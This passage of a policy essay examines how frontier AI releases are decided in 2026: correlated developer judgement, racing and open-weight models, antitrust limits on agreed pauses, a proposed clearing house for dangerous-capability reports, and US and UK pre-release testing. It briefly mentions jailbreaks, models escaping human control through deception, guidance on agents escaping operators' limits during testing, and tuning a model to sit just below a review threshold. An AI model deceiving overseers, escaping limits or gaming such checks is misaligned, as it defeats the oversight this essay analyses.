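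Real developers do not judge independently, because they hire from the same small group of researchers, use many of the same tests and read each other's publications. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10%, the same as for one developer. If they shared a conclusion half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%.

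Correlation also makes second opinions less useful. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that someone in this position should give weight to the rest of the group's views, for instance by following the majority. If five developers with independent judgement decided by majority vote, a wrongful release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that would be below 1%. If they all relied on the same faulty test, the chance would stay at 10%. An outside evaluator therefore helps most when it uses different methods from the developers.

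Giving every party a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose releasing a model would do more good than harm because defenders need it, but each party has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If any party can block the release, a group of five will block it 41% of the time, a group of ten 65% of the time, and a group of 27 governments, the number in the EU, 94% of the time. A sensible procedure would require approval from more than one party, but not from all of them, to release a model.

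The calculation best fits a release that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have withdrawn it or tightened its safeguards, and nobody has shown that releasing it was a mistake. Still, the curse explains why Anthropic's caution in April could not settle the question, since the public's access also depended on other developers' decisions.

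### Rivals and open-weight models

The example assumes that developers care only about whether release is safe. They also compete for customers, staff and investors, which gives them a reason to interpret doubtful evidence as supporting release. If that pressure raised each developer's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one of five releasing the model would rise from 41% to 67%.

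Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to this situation. Two developers would both rather slow down than race, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so they race. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) points to a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped, since none could be confident that the others would.

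People inside the companies describe the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks. But they came after a serious accident, and a long pause would be harder to justify to investors while a rival sold the same capability.

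Open-weight models limit how long any of this can last. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July allow a rough estimate of how far such models lag behind. In what appears to be the same simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, but not as far as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by the end of that month. So on this exercise Kimi K3 was about five months behind, and the British institute estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double in roughly that time. Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, but nobody can yet say by how much, because it never achieved the most severe outcome. The five-month estimate is based on one model and a few attempts, so the true lag could easily be a month or two shorter or longer.

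If the lag is five months, withholding a model gives defenders at most about five months before anyone can download something similar. The delay's value depends on how much they can repair in that time. By 2 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. At that rate, a delay protects software whose owners act quickly and leaves most of the rest exposed. Once similar weights are public, keeping a model from defenders does little to stop attackers.

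Developers disagree about whether to restrict open-weight models. In July, a group of technology companies published an open letter defending such models, and Simon Willison, a programmer who follows the industry, noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position. Anthropic warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. It also called for action against companies that copy other developers' models.

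### What restriction costs defenders

In a plan it published in April, OpenAI argued that if attackers will soon have these capabilities anyway, a developer that withholds its model may mainly hurt people who follow the rules. According to TechInformed, the company wanted to give trusted defenders advanced models under tighter controls, instead of reserving them for a small group of approved organisations. A criminal can use a stolen account or a freely available model, but a town's IT department will probably do neither and may not know that a better tool exists.

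OpenAI offers some evidence that wide access leads to repairs. By mid-April, its code-scanning product, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. A month later, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since people who scan their own code can fix it at once, while Anthropic was sending reports to strangers. But that difference supports OpenAI's case for giving the tool to whoever maintains the code.

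OpenAI's own restrictions have the same drawback. Before Astra's release, it admitted that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. It also said Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced security work after a small group of testers. In late November, Blue users were still under the standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on the change. Independent researchers, who cannot apply for Red, therefore had to use a less capable model for anything Astra refused to do.

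Access alone does not fix flaws, however. OpenAI wrote in August that a report of a flaw does not protect an organisation, and a small water company may have nobody to install the patch. OpenAI later committed $1 billion to defenders with few resources. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* lists water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks and open-source software among the company's priorities, and the support includes training and technical help. This seems a better answer than wider access alone. It also brings OpenAI new users, so arguing for openness suits its business, just as arguing for caution suits Anthropic's.

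### What companies can agree among themselves

Developers could try to solve the problem together, and they already share some information, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025, its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum in April 2026 to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. If this works, models that depend on such copying should lag further behind. Even for this purpose, the companies were unsure what competition law allowed them to share.

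It is harder to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release, because each company writes its own framework. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, which it can do without anyone's permission. It is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It has also promised to develop voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support. Common measurements would make models easier to compare. But the Forum cannot fine a member or stop a release, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI do not belong to it.

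A binding agreement would make such rules enforceable, but it might be illegal. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement regardless of the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a promise not to develop or sell certain models looks a lot like one.

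Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a safety test would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract would carry the most risk, and an arrangement in which each company separately hired the same auditor would fall in between. The firm commitments, mutual checks and penalties for cheating that would make companies keep to a pause are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

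A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety, the US Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

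US law protects some cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes a 2015 statute that creates an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Another statute requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, but it doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. In December 2024, the antitrust authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new ones.

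The issue became urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman thought companies could begin without a waiver. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that an agreed slowdown would give customers less for their money. Public statements of support may fall well short of an agreement in the legal sense, but the subscribers sued before the companies had announced any detailed terms, which makes the lawyers' caution easier to understand.

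US officials were unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The French developer Mistral similarly accused some established companies of seeking rules that would favour them (The Indian Express, *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*). This suspicion is reasonable, because a pause among leading developers could protect their position, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

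The officials also said that companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns and pointed to a 2014 policy statement on sharing cyber threat information. That statement covers technical details such as the signs of an attack, but not necessarily agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. American developers can therefore warn each other about a model's capabilities with fairly little legal risk, but they cannot safely agree to withhold the model.

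EU law raises the same difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting production or technical development. It applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect the European market, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike that agreement, which held back a safeguard, an AI pause would be meant to allow time to develop one. But the case shows that an agreement about technology can be a cartel even if it doesn't involve prices.

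Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101 if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves some competition in place. A short pause, triggered by a published test and open to any developer, would have a better chance of meeting these conditions than an open-ended promise to slow down. The companies would have to judge this themselves and risk a fine if the Commission disagreed.

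Legislation could remove most of this risk. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring with each other. In June, however, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a statute. EU competition law likewise does not penalise companies for conduct that legislation forces on them.

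## A clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities

American developers can warn each other about a dangerous capability with little legal risk, but the people who run power grids, hospitals and software projects need the warning most. In June 2024, nearly two years before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for warning them. A clearing house, which the paper calls the coordinator, would receive reports of what AI models can do and pass them to whoever can prepare a defence. The researchers revised their design as they interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and research groups.

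### The model from software security

The researchers borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. The maintainers then have a set time to release a patch, often 90 days, as in Anthropic's policy for the flaws Mythos Preview found. After that, the finder publishes the details. If a flaw affects many companies' products, or the finder can't reach the maintainers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact everyone involved and arrange a common publication date.

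Secrecy gives the maintainers time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. The deadline discourages the maintainers from ignoring the report, and users learn from the publication why they should install the patch.

### From finder to defender

In the scheme for AI, the finder may be the developer, an outside tester it has hired, an independent researcher or a government testing body. The finder sends the coordinator evidence of the capability, such as the results of an evaluation. An outside finder also informs the developer.

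O'Brien and colleagues use President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a starting point for deciding what is worth reporting. The order covered models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that can escape human control through deception. Many of the experts thought such definitions were too vague. Companies may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator if they fear a penalty for silence, or report nothing if they doubt that the law protects their reports.

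The coordinator sorts the reports by seriousness and sends the important ones to the government agency responsible for that kind of risk. For a serious capability, it also convenes a working group. The proposal would give the agency the means to run its own evaluations or audit the developer's, so that it would not have to take the developer's word. The researchers prefer a coordinator inside the US government, appointed by Congress, though they think an outside organisation could also fill the role.

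Defenders' options depend on the danger. If a model is good at cyberattacks, an agency can check which parts of the electricity grid need more protection, and the developer can use the model to find flaws in them. If a model could help make biological weapons, companies that produce DNA to order can improve how they screen customers' requests. In either case, the developer can restrict the model and guard its weights more closely, and cloud providers can refuse to run it. The government can also test similar models for the same capability and warn its allies.

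O'Brien and colleagues give an example in which a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. Agencies then work with the developer to find and patch flaws in several sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

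Anthropic did some of this with Mythos Preview, but it chose the defenders itself. Defenders in the example also have a full year, which is probably too long if open-weight models are only about five months behind the leading models.

By late 2026, there are many finders and possible defenders, but no general coordinator. Developers and government bodies test models for dangerous capabilities, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn each other. Biden's order also required developers of the largest models to report some test results to the US Commerce Department, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents, but a capability report should arrive before anything goes wrong. No US agency appears to be responsible for collecting capability reports of every kind and assigning them to defenders. On 2 December 2026,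 American security officials were still calling for closer coordination between government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

### Where the analogy fails

Software usually has an owner who can fix its flaws, and the same can be true of an encryption method. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the number of steps needed to recover a key from HAWK's smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic posted the result on NIST's forum the day it published the paper. ap Verlag's *Knackt KI die E-Mail-Verschlüsselung?*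 reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme before anyone had put it into service. Withdrawing it removed the danger from HAWK, but Mythos Preview could still look for weaknesses in other schemes.

Telling more people about a capability does not remove it from a model's weights. The developer can train the model to refuse requests, or delete the model. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that other states might be unable to verify that every copy was gone, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Deleting one model also does not stop anyone from training another. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, if a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable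 one would need between about 1,700 and 33,000 chips a year from now, over the same training time.

The time available to defenders therefore depends on how fast other developers progress, and a coordinator cannot extend it by asking the finder to wait. O'Brien and colleagues note that early warning helps only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A coordinator would have to estimate when similar models will appear, and publish the report early enough for everyone else to prepare, even if the first defenders haven't finished.

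The analogy works best for cyberattacks, because a model that breaks into software has to use particular flaws, which maintainers can patch. It works less well for biological weapons, because the human body can't be patched. Defenders depend instead on measures such as screening DNA orders and developing vaccines, which may not be ready in time even with a warning.

### The lattice results of November 2026

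On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. Much of today's encryption relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST has therefore issued standards for replacements, including ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy by eye in two dimensions, but no known method is fast enough in hundreds of dimensions. To save space, both standards use structured lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern that an attacker might be able to exploit.

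Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment is by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers that included some of these early recipients. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government, and that researchers in the field learned of the finding after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November. Congress may have known less, since hours before publication two members asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

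Rumours spread well before the papers came out. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, recounts that on 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were sitting on cryptographic "bombshells". Others speculated that someone had broken RSA. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew about the paper from a briefing, posted a hash of its title. A hash protects a long document well, but people can guess a short title and check whether it produces the same hash. Hoskinson had not mixed in random text to prevent this, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title. Anthropic published the papers that evening.

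CIRG released its assessment at about the same time. Anthropic's main result was an attack that would run on a quantum computer. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, far more slowly than that of earlier attacks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use components of size 256. If the exponent were exactly log<sub>2</sub> 256, which is 8, the attack would take 256<sup>8</sup>, or 2<sup>64</sup>, steps, which is alarmingly few.

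However, the formula leaves out constants and other factors that are enormous. CIRG estimated that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The new attack's advantage also appears only as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. The formula alone could have caused a panic, so the disclosure needed to include an outside assessment.

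CIRG concluded that the attack was far from breaking either standard, though it expected improvements soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

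There is no public sign that any EU body received the results in advance. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued advice on 3 December, citing recent publications by AI companies and US security agencies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Computersicherheit* (2026). A Commission spokesman responded the same day, when journalists asked about the American warnings, according to Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an assessment that found no realistic threat, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. European authorities lost little by hearing late, because no system in use needed repair. If the attack had been practical, they could have started repairs up to two weeks after the Americans.

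Anthropic ran this disclosure without an official coordinator. It chose the early readers, and volunteers assessed the danger. The volunteers were able to reassure the public on the day of publication, which would have been much harder without early access to the papers. But nobody was responsible for answering the rumours. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked afterwards why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait. A coordinator could have announced a few days earlier that systems in use were safe from this attack, without revealing how the attack worked.

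### The unpublished encryption findings

Two days after Anthropic's papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the US government's own, announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reports that the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. The agency declined to name the algorithms affected.

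These findings followed a route closer to the one O'Brien and colleagues had proposed. The companies reported privately to the government, which informed the NCSC through classified channels and then warned the public without giving details. EU governments seem to have received less information. According to Presse Augsburg's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, BSI wrote only that it could not rule out public or unpublished results that would endanger encryption. BSI may have known more than it published, but Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU*, which retells a report by Politico, describes European officials trying to assess the risks and calm the public without reliable information.

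The Commission had just proposed a law, the draft Quantum Act of 25 November, that could help it respond to such a warning. The act would let the Commission set binding deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption, as Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* reports. But to choose a sensible deadline, the Commission would need to know which encryption methods had weakened and by how much.

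The secrecy also hindered defenders in the United States. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes security experts piecing together hints. Soghoian also worries that rushing to replace encryption could bring down important systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed which algorithms the NSA flagged in its guidance and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Attackers can read the same guidance, so withholding the algorithm's name may protect less than officials hope.

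### Leaks, national interests and reasons to stay silent

A clearing house would create a risk of leaks. If each of 21 people who see a report has a 2% chance of accidentally revealing some of it, the chance that at least one does is about 35%. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore use secure channels, tell people in a planned order, and share information only with those who need it. A grid operator, for example, needs to know which equipment to replace but not how the attack works. Not having a clearing house also risks leaks, because researchers who don't know whom to trust may publish what they have found.

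A coordinator inside the US government could also put American interests first. The 2024 proposal lists ways to warn other countries, including through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. No EU country is a member. The US government would decide which allies to tell, and it might want to exploit a flaw before helping anyone fix it.

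The NSA's history makes this a serious concern. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that it had pushed a flawed random number generator into a NIST standard (Freedom Bunker, *It’s About Keeping It From You*, 2026). The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions to keep a vulnerability secret.

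An independent coordinator would be another safeguard, and CIRG, a volunteer panel of cryptographers, shows how quickly specialists can organise one for a single field. It has urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Such reports would help people decide which methods to abandon and what to use instead. But CIRG cannot assess a biological danger or order a power company to act. A European coordinator that received reports at the same time as the American one would reduce the dependence on Washington, but more people would then be able to leak them.

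Developers also have reasons not to report. A government office with poor security could leak their trade secrets, and a worrying result could damage their reputation. Testing a model could itself create legal trouble if, for example, the model worked out classified information about nuclear weapons. In 2024, employees and outside testers who had signed confidentiality agreements had no specific legal protection if they went to the authorities. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but O'Brien and colleagues want clear legal rules for reports from anyone outside government.

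After the encryption findings, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause related research and limit any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which retells a *Financial Times* report. The request may have been sensible, but a company that expects to lose a line of research after reporting a finding has another reason to delay its next report.

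Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, since a company could no longer gain an advantage by legally staying silent while its rivals reported. O'Brien and colleagues recommend stronger requirements together with legal protection and a standard form. The rules would have to define a reportable result precisely enough that companies can't use the wording to avoid reporting and don't submit every minor test. They would also have to prevent honest reports from being used as evidence for fines, which is a reason to separate the office that receives reports from the one that punishes violations. Because a developer can report only what it has looked for, the proposal also calls for government bodies that can test models themselves.

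## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

CAISI and UK AISI both depend on developers for access to models before release. The American and British governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them.

### How CAISI tests a model

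OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

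Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version would refuse many of the testers' requests, which would show how good the safeguards are but not what an attacker could do after getting past them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and give regular feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful for questions about weapons because an expert may need secret information to judge a model's answer. CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides whether to change anything.

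CAISI also helps create new tests. In October, its partner Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, published DualChem, a chemistry test. Its 600 questions cover dual-use subjects such as designing molecules. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

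The centre does this on $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

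CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes this to an instruction in June from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Associated Press confirms that publication stopped, but not who ordered it. The centre still produces guidance. In October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' limits during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

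### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules when he took office, and his administration resisted new oversight of AI for more than a year. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the later change of policy to models that could find and exploit serious flaws by themselves, such as Mythos Preview. In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government review mandatory.

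A later draft gave the government 90 days to review each model. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, with the review period cut to 30 days.

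The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a voluntary procedure. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to any other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

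If these rules had applied in the spring, the government could have examined Mythos Preview before any Glasswing partner received it. The review would not necessarily have delayed the project, because Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for six weeks when the company announced it. Thirty days could be more of a burden for a developer that finishes a model shortly before launch.

The threshold for a covered model is classified, so a developer cannot tell on its own whether a model exceeds it. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the procedure. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

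The order also shifts authority within the government. CAISI is industry's main point of contact for testing, but the order gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. The NSA decides which models are covered. It has much more experience of cyberattacks than a standards agency, but Grimm writes in *Getting frontier access* that it also already uses Mythos to conduct attacks. The NSA may therefore care as much about getting a model early as about making its release safe.

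The order also told the Treasury to form a clearing house for software flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate the search for flaws, check what people found and help distribute patches. The government launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. GOLD EAGLE could relieve some of the overload on software maintainers. But it deals with software flaws, whereas the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also collect reports on what AI models can do.

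### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished by the deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August but gave the public no details. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

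Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued four government bodies. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the group also wanted the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the rules on access to frontier models. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

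The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the postponed ceremony. The draft apparently includes a discussion with government lawyers about legal authority.

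The government claimed three exemptions from the Act for the framework, which protect classified information, information covered by other secrecy laws, and internal or legal deliberations. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier position. TecnoAndroid had reported that the benchmark for covered models was classified but the framework was not, and that a spokesperson defended withholding the framework by saying that unclassified documents do not have to be available to everyone. Officials may consider part of the text classified, or they may have changed their minds. The framework still appears to be unpublished in early December.

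The public therefore knows the order's limits (up to 30 days, and a threshold chosen by the NSA) but not how officials apply them. There is no public definition of a covered model. An article that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court says the framework "apparently excludes open weight models". If so, it omits models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Moonshot AI would have had little reason to volunteer Kimi K3 for an American review anyway, but American developers also publish open-weight models.

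In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed it to selected technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this helps the biggest companies. A company that has read the rules can plan its launch around the review and knows how the government will protect its trade secrets. A start-up may not learn that the rules apply to it until its model is nearly ready, when it could lose customers or funding by waiting a month.

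Protect Democracy is more worried about favouritism. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* accuses the administration of having used regulation to reward some companies and punish others. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. TecnoAndroid reports that a judge has since found the administration's blacklisting of the company unlawful. If officials can speed up or delay a review without publishing the criteria, a company that suspects unfair treatment will struggle to prove it.

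There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Scale withheld the DualChem questions because models learn tests that circulate widely, which makes their scores much less meaningful. Someone who knew the exact cyber threshold could also adjust a model to fall just below it. These reasons apply to the benchmark but are much weaker for the deadlines, the confidentiality terms and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the government could publish without revealing any test questions.

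### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023. Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls UK AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

The institute uses some of this money to compete for staff. Grimm writes that it can pay more than the British government usually does and can employ people who are not British citizens. He contrasts it with the European Commission's AI Office, where fixed pay scales and months-long hiring make it hard to attract top specialists. The institute needs skilled staff because its testing is voluntary, and developers have little reason to give model access to people who know less about the model than their own engineers.

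UK AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It measures the models' capabilities and how well their safeguards hold, and has published detailed results, including for Mythos Preview. Outsiders have depended even more on UK AISI's results since the American centre stopped publishing.

Developers cooperate partly because government testers do useful work for them. When Anthropic signed its American agreement in 2024, its policy chief, Jack Clark, told Jackson that government testers would help the company find and reduce risks. Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Government testers can also make a company's claims more believable, as the British institute did for Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview.

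The institute's lack of power may also make cooperation easier, because a developer that shows it an unsafe model does not risk a fine, as it might with a regulator. But the institute depends on companies to invite it to test their models, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. Its Mythos report shows no obvious sign of such caution, since it was open about the limits of its results. The more immediate weakness is that a company can stop sending models.

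### The dispute over who tests first

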